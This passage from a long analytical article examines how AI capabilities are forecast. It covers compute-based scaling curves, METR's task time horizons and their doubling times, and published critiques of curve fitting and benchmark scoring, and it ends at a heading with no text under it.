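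In a separate analysis, the team fit a boundary to model size and release date instead of compute, and used it to estimate the score that the top 2% of 13-billion-parameter models could exceed on MATH Level 5. The estimate rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A model of that size trained on 13 trillion tokens would use about 10^24 FLOP, and the compute curve in the table gives 54% for that amount. A forecaster relying on that curve could therefore have been about 40 points too low by early 2026. The comparison is rough because the 94% is a fitted value at the edge of the data, but even half that error would make the forecast useless for planning.

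The corresponding estimate for MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52% even though the boundary on that benchmark was stable, probably because developers trained later models of the same size on much more text. The extra training increased the models' compute, so they moved along the compute curve instead of above it. Compute appears to be the better predictor on tests like this one, which depend heavily on knowledge.

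The relation can also disappear as a benchmark ages. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, which used six different tests, all the benchmarks had saturated by the third of four periods. More compute then brought little or no improvement on any except MMLU. The paper suggests that the tests were too old or contaminated. A forecaster who expected the earlier slope to continue would have overestimated the benefit of a larger training run.

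Zhang and colleagues handle such changes by refitting the curve when too many new models exceed it. Testing a well-chosen sample of models recovers nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the resources needed to test every model, and with 5% on GPQA and MuSR. Refitting keeps the curve up to date, but a developer who had already committed to a training run based on the old curve would learn of the error too late.

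### Why compute predicts less at the frontier

The team also applied the method to frontier models, including closed ones, whose compute was known or estimated. Scores on the hardest part of GPQA rose clearly with compute. On MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, models with more compute did no better. This matches the results for open models and suggests that something other than pretraining compute explains which frontier models are best at mathematics. Reasoning models are an obvious candidate, since they get much of their ability from reinforcement learning and from computation while answering, and Pimpale and colleagues' compute figures included neither.

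The data on compute are also getting worse. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates instead of training compute to forecast frontier models' performance, partly because developers no longer disclose the compute for most of these models. Outsiders estimate it from chip counts, prices and speed, and their estimates can be badly wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records.

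*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that this limit covers post-training as well. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied that an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 models had been 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov thought that several of them had probably used less than 10^26, which would make the guess at least three times too high for those models. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.25, as in the first example of a sigmoid above, a threefold error in compute can turn a 50% forecast into a 60% one. Overestimates concentrated in recent models do more damage, because they move the strongest models too far to the right on the plot, which makes the curve look flatter than it is and the next forecast too low.

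Anthropic's disclosure gives an upper limit for most models instead of a compute figure for each, so nobody can use it to place a particular Claude model on a curve. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that money can go to experiments and to running models for customers, so the total is also a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

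Accurate figures would not solve the larger problem raised in Kaplan's article, which is that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But if developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, a curve fit to last year's models will be too low for this year's. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, and with the same slope as before, a compute curve that correctly gives 50% today would be about 4 points too low after three months and 28 points too low after two years, when the true score would be 78%. Testing the curve on the next quarter's models would therefore barely detect an error that would ruin a forecast over the time it takes to plan and build a large training run.

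This calculation assumes that progress helps equally on every task, but the stable boundaries on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are evidence that it doesn't. The calculation also assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little or even do harm in small training runs, and become more valuable as compute grows. A forecaster therefore can't correct an old curve by multiplying every model's compute by the same number. If the newest techniques favour large runs, a curve fit mostly to small models will be too low for large ones, even if every model in the fit is recent.

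### Evidence that would restore confidence

Better compute records would help most, and only developers can supply them. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute. To be useful for forecasting capabilities, the data would have to include a figure for each model, with pretraining and post-training listed separately. Independent checks would matter too, because a company may have commercial or political reasons to make its training runs look small or large.

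The curves also need a harder test, in which a boundary fit to the smaller models of one period is used to predict the larger models of a period at least a year later. *Prescriptive Scaling* already has the data for this. Under more controlled conditions, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts were useful up to about a hundredfold increase in compute and unreliable beyond it, but it tested only one set of models on one benchmark. If a boundary fit across many developers' models gave useful forecasts over nearly that range, and clearly beat a forecast based on release date alone, there would be good reason to use it for planning.

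A forecaster could also add algorithmic progress to the equation. Epoch AI has used its capability scale to estimate how much of the improvement in frontier models came from more compute and how much from better software. The forecaster could use such an estimate to convert a planned compute budget into the equivalent amount of compute under older methods. But this would require projecting the trend in software progress, so the forecast would again depend on the date as well as the budget.

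## The case for extrapolating task time horizons

If a forecast based on compute ends up depending on the date, a forecaster can leave compute out and project measured ability by release date alone. This requires a scale that will still be meaningful for models released several years from now. METR, a research non-profit, built one based on how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on tasks of very different lengths and estimated the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. Among the leading models, this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

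### How METR measures a time horizon

The original suite contained 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of them, the person picks out the shell script from a list of four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and about 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes nearly an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours. Software scores every task.

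METR hired skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they could and recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without a usable human time, METR relied on estimates. The professionals had no prior knowledge of the projects, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster.

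Each model then attempts the same tasks as an agent, with software that lets it run commands and see the results. It gets several tries at each task, and METR records how often it succeeds. The team fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, σ is the sigmoid function introduced earlier, and h and β are constants for that model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other constant, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 80% time horizon the odds of success are four to one, which gives:

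80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 50 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 10 minutes. Its chance of success would be about 64% on a 25-minute task and 36% on a 100-minute task.

To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that were the best of their time, and draws a straight line through the points. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the estimation doesn't force the points onto a line. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fit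 the models released up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. People often misread it as the time the agent spends working, but agents usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

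### Why human time is a useful scale

Extrapolating time horizons requires only each model's release date and access to the model, so forecasters can include models from companies that keep their compute secret. They also don't have to estimate how much extra compute a better training technique is equivalent to, because any improvement that helps a model finish longer tasks lengthens its time horizon, whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better use of tools.

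The unit also remains useful after any single benchmark becomes obsolete. As *interpreting the metr time horizons post* points out, nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AIs in 2035, because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge them. A forecast in hours can refer to tests that don't exist yet. The same scale covers GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and models that can complete a day's programming. Ho and colleagues' capability scale also combines many benchmarks, but a score of 150 on Epoch AI's version means little to anyone unfamiliar with the index, whereas most people have some idea of what a week's work involves. This is probably why the graph became so influential. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes the forecasting group AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very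 capable AIs".

Exponential growth also limits how much errors in the measured horizons affect the forecast. Suppose every horizon is ten times too long because real work is harder than the test tasks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, correcting the error would delay the forecast date for any given ability by less than two years. An error in the doubling time matters more because its effect grows with the distance of the forecast.

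Kwa and colleagues checked the growth rate in several ways. When they left out the very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. They also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, which has its own estimates of how long each problem takes a person. Time horizons on that benchmark also grew exponentially, but with a shorter doubling time, possibly because the estimates were too low for the easier problems. These checks support exponential growth, but even in the original paper the rate depended on the tasks.

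### From seven months to under four

The paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* put the faster pace at one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

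METR revised its suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the team added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because some tasks were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The new total was 228. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again and calculated doubling times for three periods:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
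| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Many discussions of the graph began to cite a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, instead of seven months, although the estimate for the whole period had not changed. It could hardly have changed much, because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The fall from 165 to 131 days came largely from the new tasks, which made the line steeper by lowering the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Both estimates used mostly the same models, so the estimated rate of progress rose by about a quarter with little new information about how fast AI had improved.

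*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new suite includes open-ended tasks that test judgment and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The time horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Faisal adds, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

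The doubling times of seven, 4.3 and 3.6 months come from different periods and tasks, so comparing them doesn't establish a steady acceleration. January's estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months, which is shorter than November's figure. The data support the claim that growth since about 2024 has been much faster than the average since 2019. Ho and colleagues found a speed-up on their own scale that began at about the same time.

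### Testing the extrapolation

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. If horizons doubled every seven months, the horizon thirteen months later, in March 2026, would be 50 × 2^(13/7) minutes, or about 3 hours. If they doubled every four months, it would be about 8 hours. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from around that time, had a horizon of 16 hours or more. It published the estimate in May and warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the figure is a lower bound.

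Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little earlier and is a clearer test, because its estimate has an upper limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extrapolating one year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a seven-month doubling time gives 2.7 hours, well below the interval. A four-month doubling time gives 6.7 hours, near the bottom of the interval.

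METR changed its tasks between the starting point and these results, but this explains at most a small part of the miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the revised tasks was 60 minutes, and starting from that figure raises the two forecasts for March 2026 to 3.6 and 9.5 hours. The effect on the strongest models is harder to judge. If the new tasks inflated the Mythos figure by 55%, as much as they raised GPT-5's, correcting for this would lower it from 16 hours to about 10, almost three times the 3.6 hours forecast from the seven-month rate.

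The paper correctly forecast that horizons would keep growing exponentially, but its headline rate was too slow. The forecast was still useful. Going from 50 minutes to 16 hours takes 4.3 doublings, and the seven-month rate gives 1.9, while a forecast of no change gives none. The faster rate that the paper raised as a possibility was more accurate, but a reader in March 2025 had good reason to prefer the seven-month rate, which was based on six years of data rather than six data points.

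After the January revision, forecasters still had to choose which trend to extrapolate. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. Extrapolating a year ahead gives 19 hours with the doubling time since 2019, 37 hours with the one since 2023, and 93 hours with the one since 2024. METR published all three doubling times on the same day, from the same data. If "about a working week" means 40 hours, the trend since 2023 was very close. But that is only one result, on another new suite, and in January nobody had a strong reason to choose the trend since 2023 over the one since 2024.

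The forecast depends on the starting model as well as the starting year. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend, starting from Opus 4.5, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same seven-month doubling time gives only about 7 hours. Restarting the line from the newest model corrects for the old line's past errors, which can make a rate that has been too slow for a year look reasonable.

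This difficulty arises because the method doesn't explain why horizons grow. A forecaster can ignore compute, data and training technique while they keep changing as they did before, but when developers start doing something new, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, the plot shows the effect only afterwards. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly. That argument may be right, but it relies on information that the trend doesn't include, and the November figure doesn't support it so far.

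### Too few long tasks

The original suite had only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range the best models' horizons moved through during 2025. Solving one or two more of these tasks could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but on none of the about six tasks between two and four hours, many of which were cybersecurity exercises. The fitted curve, which had to accommodate both results, put the model's horizon at 59 minutes. A different handful of tasks could easily have produced a higher estimate.

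Descriptions of the longer tasks were also public, and many of these tasks involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, which developers were already working to improve. A company could therefore raise its models' horizons by training them on similar tasks, even without meaning to. METR looked for signs of this by removing the tasks whose full text is public, about 15% of the suite. Most horizons changed by no more than about 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 completed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was generally strong at this type of problem, so the gain may well be real. Even so, a few tasks can greatly change the horizon measured for a leading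 model.

The January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that the team must build much longer ones as models improve. Building them is expensive, because timing four people on each of 30 week-long tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice as long as all the human attempts in the original study.

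The need for new tasks also weakens the argument that hours remain a useful unit from one benchmark to the next. Hours are still meaningful when a suite saturates, but a trend that spans two suites is reliable only if hour-long tasks in both are about equally hard for an AI. The January changes to the GPT-4 and GPT-5 estimates suggest that this was only roughly true.

### Wide intervals

The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 15 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. The measurement is therefore too imprecise to show whether the model was behind the recent trend or far ahead of it, and ranking by horizon makes little sense for models released in the same month. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so they mostly reflect how much the estimate might have changed with other tasks.

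METR argues that individual estimates can be imprecise without much affecting the trend. An error of a factor of two in one model's time horizon moves it by one doubling, whereas the trend since 2019 covers well over ten. The errors are also correlated, because a set of tasks that favours one model tends to favour its rivals too, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest. This argument is good for the trend since 2019 but weaker for the trend since 2024, which covers fewer models and doublings and depends heavily on the newest models, whose measurements are the worst.

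### Choices in the curve

The estimates for frontier models also depend on how METR fits the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made the curves slightly too flat, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Alexander Barry then examined other modelling choices for METR and found that most reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon estimates for recent models further.

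One cause is that strong models sometimes fail very easy tasks. The logistic formula assigns such failures an extremely low probability, so fitting them flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was better than the real one. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Because the 50% horizon can fall when a model improves, it is a poor guide to small differences between models.

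Noise in the task lengths probably also inflates the horizons. Where METR had estimated a task's length without a timed attempt, Barry estimated that 80% of the figures were within a factor of four of the true value. Many of the tasks recorded as 20 hours long will be shorter tasks whose length someone overestimated. Barry added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a case with no noise. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to between 7 and 8 hours. Combining this correction with other curves and using only private tasks lowered it to a little over 5 hours. Barry stresses that these corrections are very uncertain, but even the lowest result is nearly twice the 2.7 hours projected for that model at the seven-month rate.

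Errors in the human task times affect the estimated growth rate of time horizons much less than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

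An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, METR's times for those tasks would be shorter than an average professional would need, so recent horizons would be too low and the true growth rate would be faster than reported. If the estimated lengths of the long tasks that nobody completed against the clock are too high, the true growth rate would be slower than reported. More timed attempts on the longest tasks would help settle both questions.

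### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian raised a more basic problem in October 2026. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and let the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models determine the relation between the two:

log odds of success = α − β f(log t)

In this formula, α is the model's ability, β is the same for all models, and f, which can be any smooth function that never decreases, converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large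 on METR's graph.

Their method also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

Nguyen and Fithian's results make it unlikely that the speed-up since 2023 is an illusion produced as models passed quickly through an easy stretch. They plotted each model's ability, α, without converting it into human time, and rescaled it to match METR's scale. The abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Because METR's formula ignores that stretch, its horizons seem to follow the models' general ability on the suite more closely than human time. A "10-minute horizon" is therefore a less literal description of a model than it sounds, but the growth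 METR measured is still real, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that it was exponential.

The finding matters more for the future, because the relation between task length and difficulty may not stay straight for tasks longer than a day. If difficulty hardly rises between one day and one week, horizons could jump without much improvement in the models, and if it rises steeply, they could stall while models keep improving. A forecaster who extends the line to month-long tasks must assume neither will happen. METR can check that assumption only after it has built the tasks and models have begun to solve some of them.

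### What Thomas Kwa still defends

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, published a list of the metric's limitations and accepted much of the criticism. Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and considered the 80% horizons unreliable because the curve has too few parameters to fit them separately. The lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. But Kwa stood by the two estimates the project had set out to make: a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and a date of about 2030 for a horizon of one working month (167 hours) if that trend continued.

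The seven-month doubling time still describes the years from 2019 to 2025, but the 2025 paper's forecast for when models would reach a month-long horizon now looks too late. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, reaching that horizon takes 7.6 doublings, which would last until the summer of 2029 at seven months each or until September 2027 at four. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, it takes only about two. At 3.6 months each, models would get there in the middle of 2027. Even if growth immediately slowed to the old seven-month rate, they would get there in early 2028, before the paper's range of late 2028 to early 2031.

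## The case that these methods fit the past better than they predict

In January 2026, METR's data yielded three doubling times, and nobody had a strong reason to prefer one of them. Sceptics think capability forecasting in general has this problem. A researcher can choose among many curves, metrics and sets of models, and once the results are known, some combination will usually fit them well. A good fit may therefore owe more to that choice than to any regularity in AI progress. Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from re-examining other researchers' published results.

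### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often a model's score on a task follows a simple curve in its pretraining loss. They took their data from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who had trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The curve has the form

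score = a · e^(c · loss) + b

For some tasks, plotting the score against e^(c · loss) gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to the predicted loss of a larger model. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fit this pattern closely. The other 28 were irregular in one of five ways. On some, larger models did worse (inverse scaling). On others, scores changed direction (nonmonotonic), improved with a lot of scatter (noisy), showed no clear trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly (breakthrough).

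The 39% measures how often a curve fits, and the success rate for forecasts may be higher or lower. It may be higher because a sigmoid describes the breakthrough tasks better than a straight line does, and a forecaster with enough models on the steep part could have predicted them. It may be lower because a curve that fits all the existing models can still mispredict the next one. The 39% is at least similar to the 28% of BIG-Bench tasks that improved smoothly in a 2022 hand count.

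The result is consistent with the work of Gadre and colleagues, who predicted the average error over many tasks instead of the score on each one. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the same split on public leaderboards, where a general ability factor rose strongly with model size but some benchmark-specific factors hardly rose. A leaderboard curve can therefore predict average scores well but a particular skill poorly. This is a serious limitation for safety researchers, who often want to know about one dangerous ability.

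### The same models, measured differently

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so anyone comparing models trained on different text has to choose the same text to measure them all on. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. They measured every model's loss twice, once on C4 and once on code in 100 programming languages.

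On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When the team measured loss on code, the C4-trained models seemed much better because they scored higher despite worse losses. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, RedPajama looked like the better training text under one measure and C4 under the other. The models and their task scores were the same in both plots. The difference is probably because RedPajama includes source code and C4 has very little, so training on RedPajama lowers the loss on code without helping as much with conversation.

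The team also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another project, DataDecide, on ten tasks that both had used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went both up and down in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The two groups had used different architectures and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options. MMLU scores rose in both sets of results, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed greatly.

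Some of the other discrepancies have more mundane explanations. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in the DataDecide results because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer over the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' results. One group's evaluation software marked wrong answers as correct on a test called SIQA, so Lourie and colleagues left that test out of their analysis. CommonsenseQA is more worrying because nobody had made an obvious mistake and a forecaster could reasonably have used either version.

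### Accuracy depends on the wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of this irregularity to how software scores multiple-choice questions. The model first gives each option a probability, out of everything it could have written. The software then ignores all other text and rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 100%. It marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

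Here is an invented example with four options:

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Each of the other two | Loss on correct option | Correct option's share after rescaling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 3.9 | 40% | Right |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 5% | 1.6 | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 40% | 25% | 5% | 0.9 | 53% | Right |

The loss on the correct option falls with every increase in model size, but the medium model gets the question wrong because it gives one wrong option a higher probability. Only the large model has learned to give the correct option the highest probability. A forecaster who predicted the correct option's probability perfectly would still have missed the medium model's error.

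In the team's example, a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the other three options get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 45%. On a test made up of such questions, two models with the same loss on the correct answers could score 100% and 0%. Pretraining loss is even less informative because it averages over ordinary text that may be unrelated to the test.

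The team measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to count only the listed options reduced that share to about 40%. Converting them into right and wrong answers lowered the correlations further, and the other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

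The last of these drops is partly a result of how rank correlation is calculated. If the top tenth of models by compute all get a question right and the rest all get it wrong, compute perfectly separates the two groups, but its rank correlation with correctness is only 0.52. This effect can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which happens before the software marks any answer right or wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. A shift in probability between two wrong options changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so there is no reason to expect the effects to cancel out. Test writers also tend to choose tempting wrong answers, and a model at a certain stage may give many of them high probability at once. The Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities, doesn't solve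 this either, because it also depends on the wrong options.

One remedy would be to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. This has some basis, because the team found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew. But for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

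The mechanism matters less once models are good at a test, because no wrong option can outrank the correct one when the correct one has more than half the total probability. It also applies directly only to multiple-choice questions, so while it may help explain the irregular results on CommonsenseQA, it gives no reason to distrust forecasts for programming tasks or for METR's time horizons.

### Many curves through the same points

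Even forecasts of loss, which developers can supposedly predict, depend on how they fit the curve. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Of the papers that reported how many data points they used to fit each law, most used fewer than 50. Only 19 papers came with analysis code, and most reported no meaningful validation of their law.

Li and colleagues then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula repeatedly, changing one decision at a time. The original work had led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. When Li and colleagues used only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the formula put the best ratio for large compute budgets below 18. When they used only models with at least 22, it put the best ratio above 22, and neither fit gave any sign that the other result was possible.

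Fitting software starts with a guess at a law's constants and improves it step by step, and the choice of guess affected the result. On data that other researchers had reconstructed from a graph in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, starting from the published constants gave almost exactly the published law, but trying 4,500 different starting guesses turned up another law that fit the data better. A researcher who started from the published constants could therefore have believed that the data confirmed them.

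These experiments mainly concern how to divide a compute budget. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined the forecasts themselves. They fitted the same formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that fit the runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the highest and lowest curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

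Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But on synthetic data, two curves whose fitting errors were within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. The forecasts of loss differ less than the forecasts of compute because loss falls slowly as compute increases. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured, 14 times the compute lowers loss by only about 12%. A curve can therefore forecast loss fairly accurately and still be nearly useless for deciding how much compute to buy.

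The choice of curve can also change the long-term outlook. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 frontier models that METR had used to show exponential growth. The curve is steepest at 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but its steepest point lay far in the future. The new sigmoid had less than a tenth of the exponential's squared error, but Ge and colleagues had chosen its constants to minimise that error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two weren't directly comparable.

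The sigmoid would have failed almost immediately as a forecast. A sigmoid of this kind levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth. The curve passed close to the data, and GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling must have been below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, was above that ceiling on METR's revised tasks, and Opus 4.6 was far above it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's plot still showed exponential growth when it ended in May 2026.

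Ge and colleagues had not presented the sigmoid as a rigorous forecast, though. They wanted to show that the data were consistent with very different futures, and their curve fit 15 points closely but predicted the next few poorly. Their example also shows that scepticism about exponential growth needs the same testing as exponential forecasts.

### Fewer data points than models

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that language models are not independent of one another, because developers train them on similar text and sometimes on text that other models wrote. The leaderboard models that shared a few bases are an extreme case of this. If a curve underestimates one model in a family, it will probably underestimate the others.

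A standard correction for grouped data shows how much this can matter:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a family. A hundred models in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, provide about as much evidence as 18 independent models. *AI Cartography* recommends publishing an uncertainty estimate that allows for where the models came from. The sceptics' data have the same weakness, because the 200 DataDecide checkpoints that Lourie and colleagues tested came from only 25 combinations of model size and training text.

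With so few independent data points, a researcher who tries many fits will find some good ones by luck. Five curve shapes, four metrics and three rules for which models to include give 60 possible fits. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of coming close to the held-out results by accident, about three will.

Selective publication can then hide the failures. Someone who examined the 46 tasks and wrote up only the 18 that scaled smoothly would report nothing false, but readers would conclude that task performance scales reliably. Failed fits rarely appear in print, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. Selective reporting is therefore a plausible problem, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that fitting choices matter.

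### When developers change the method

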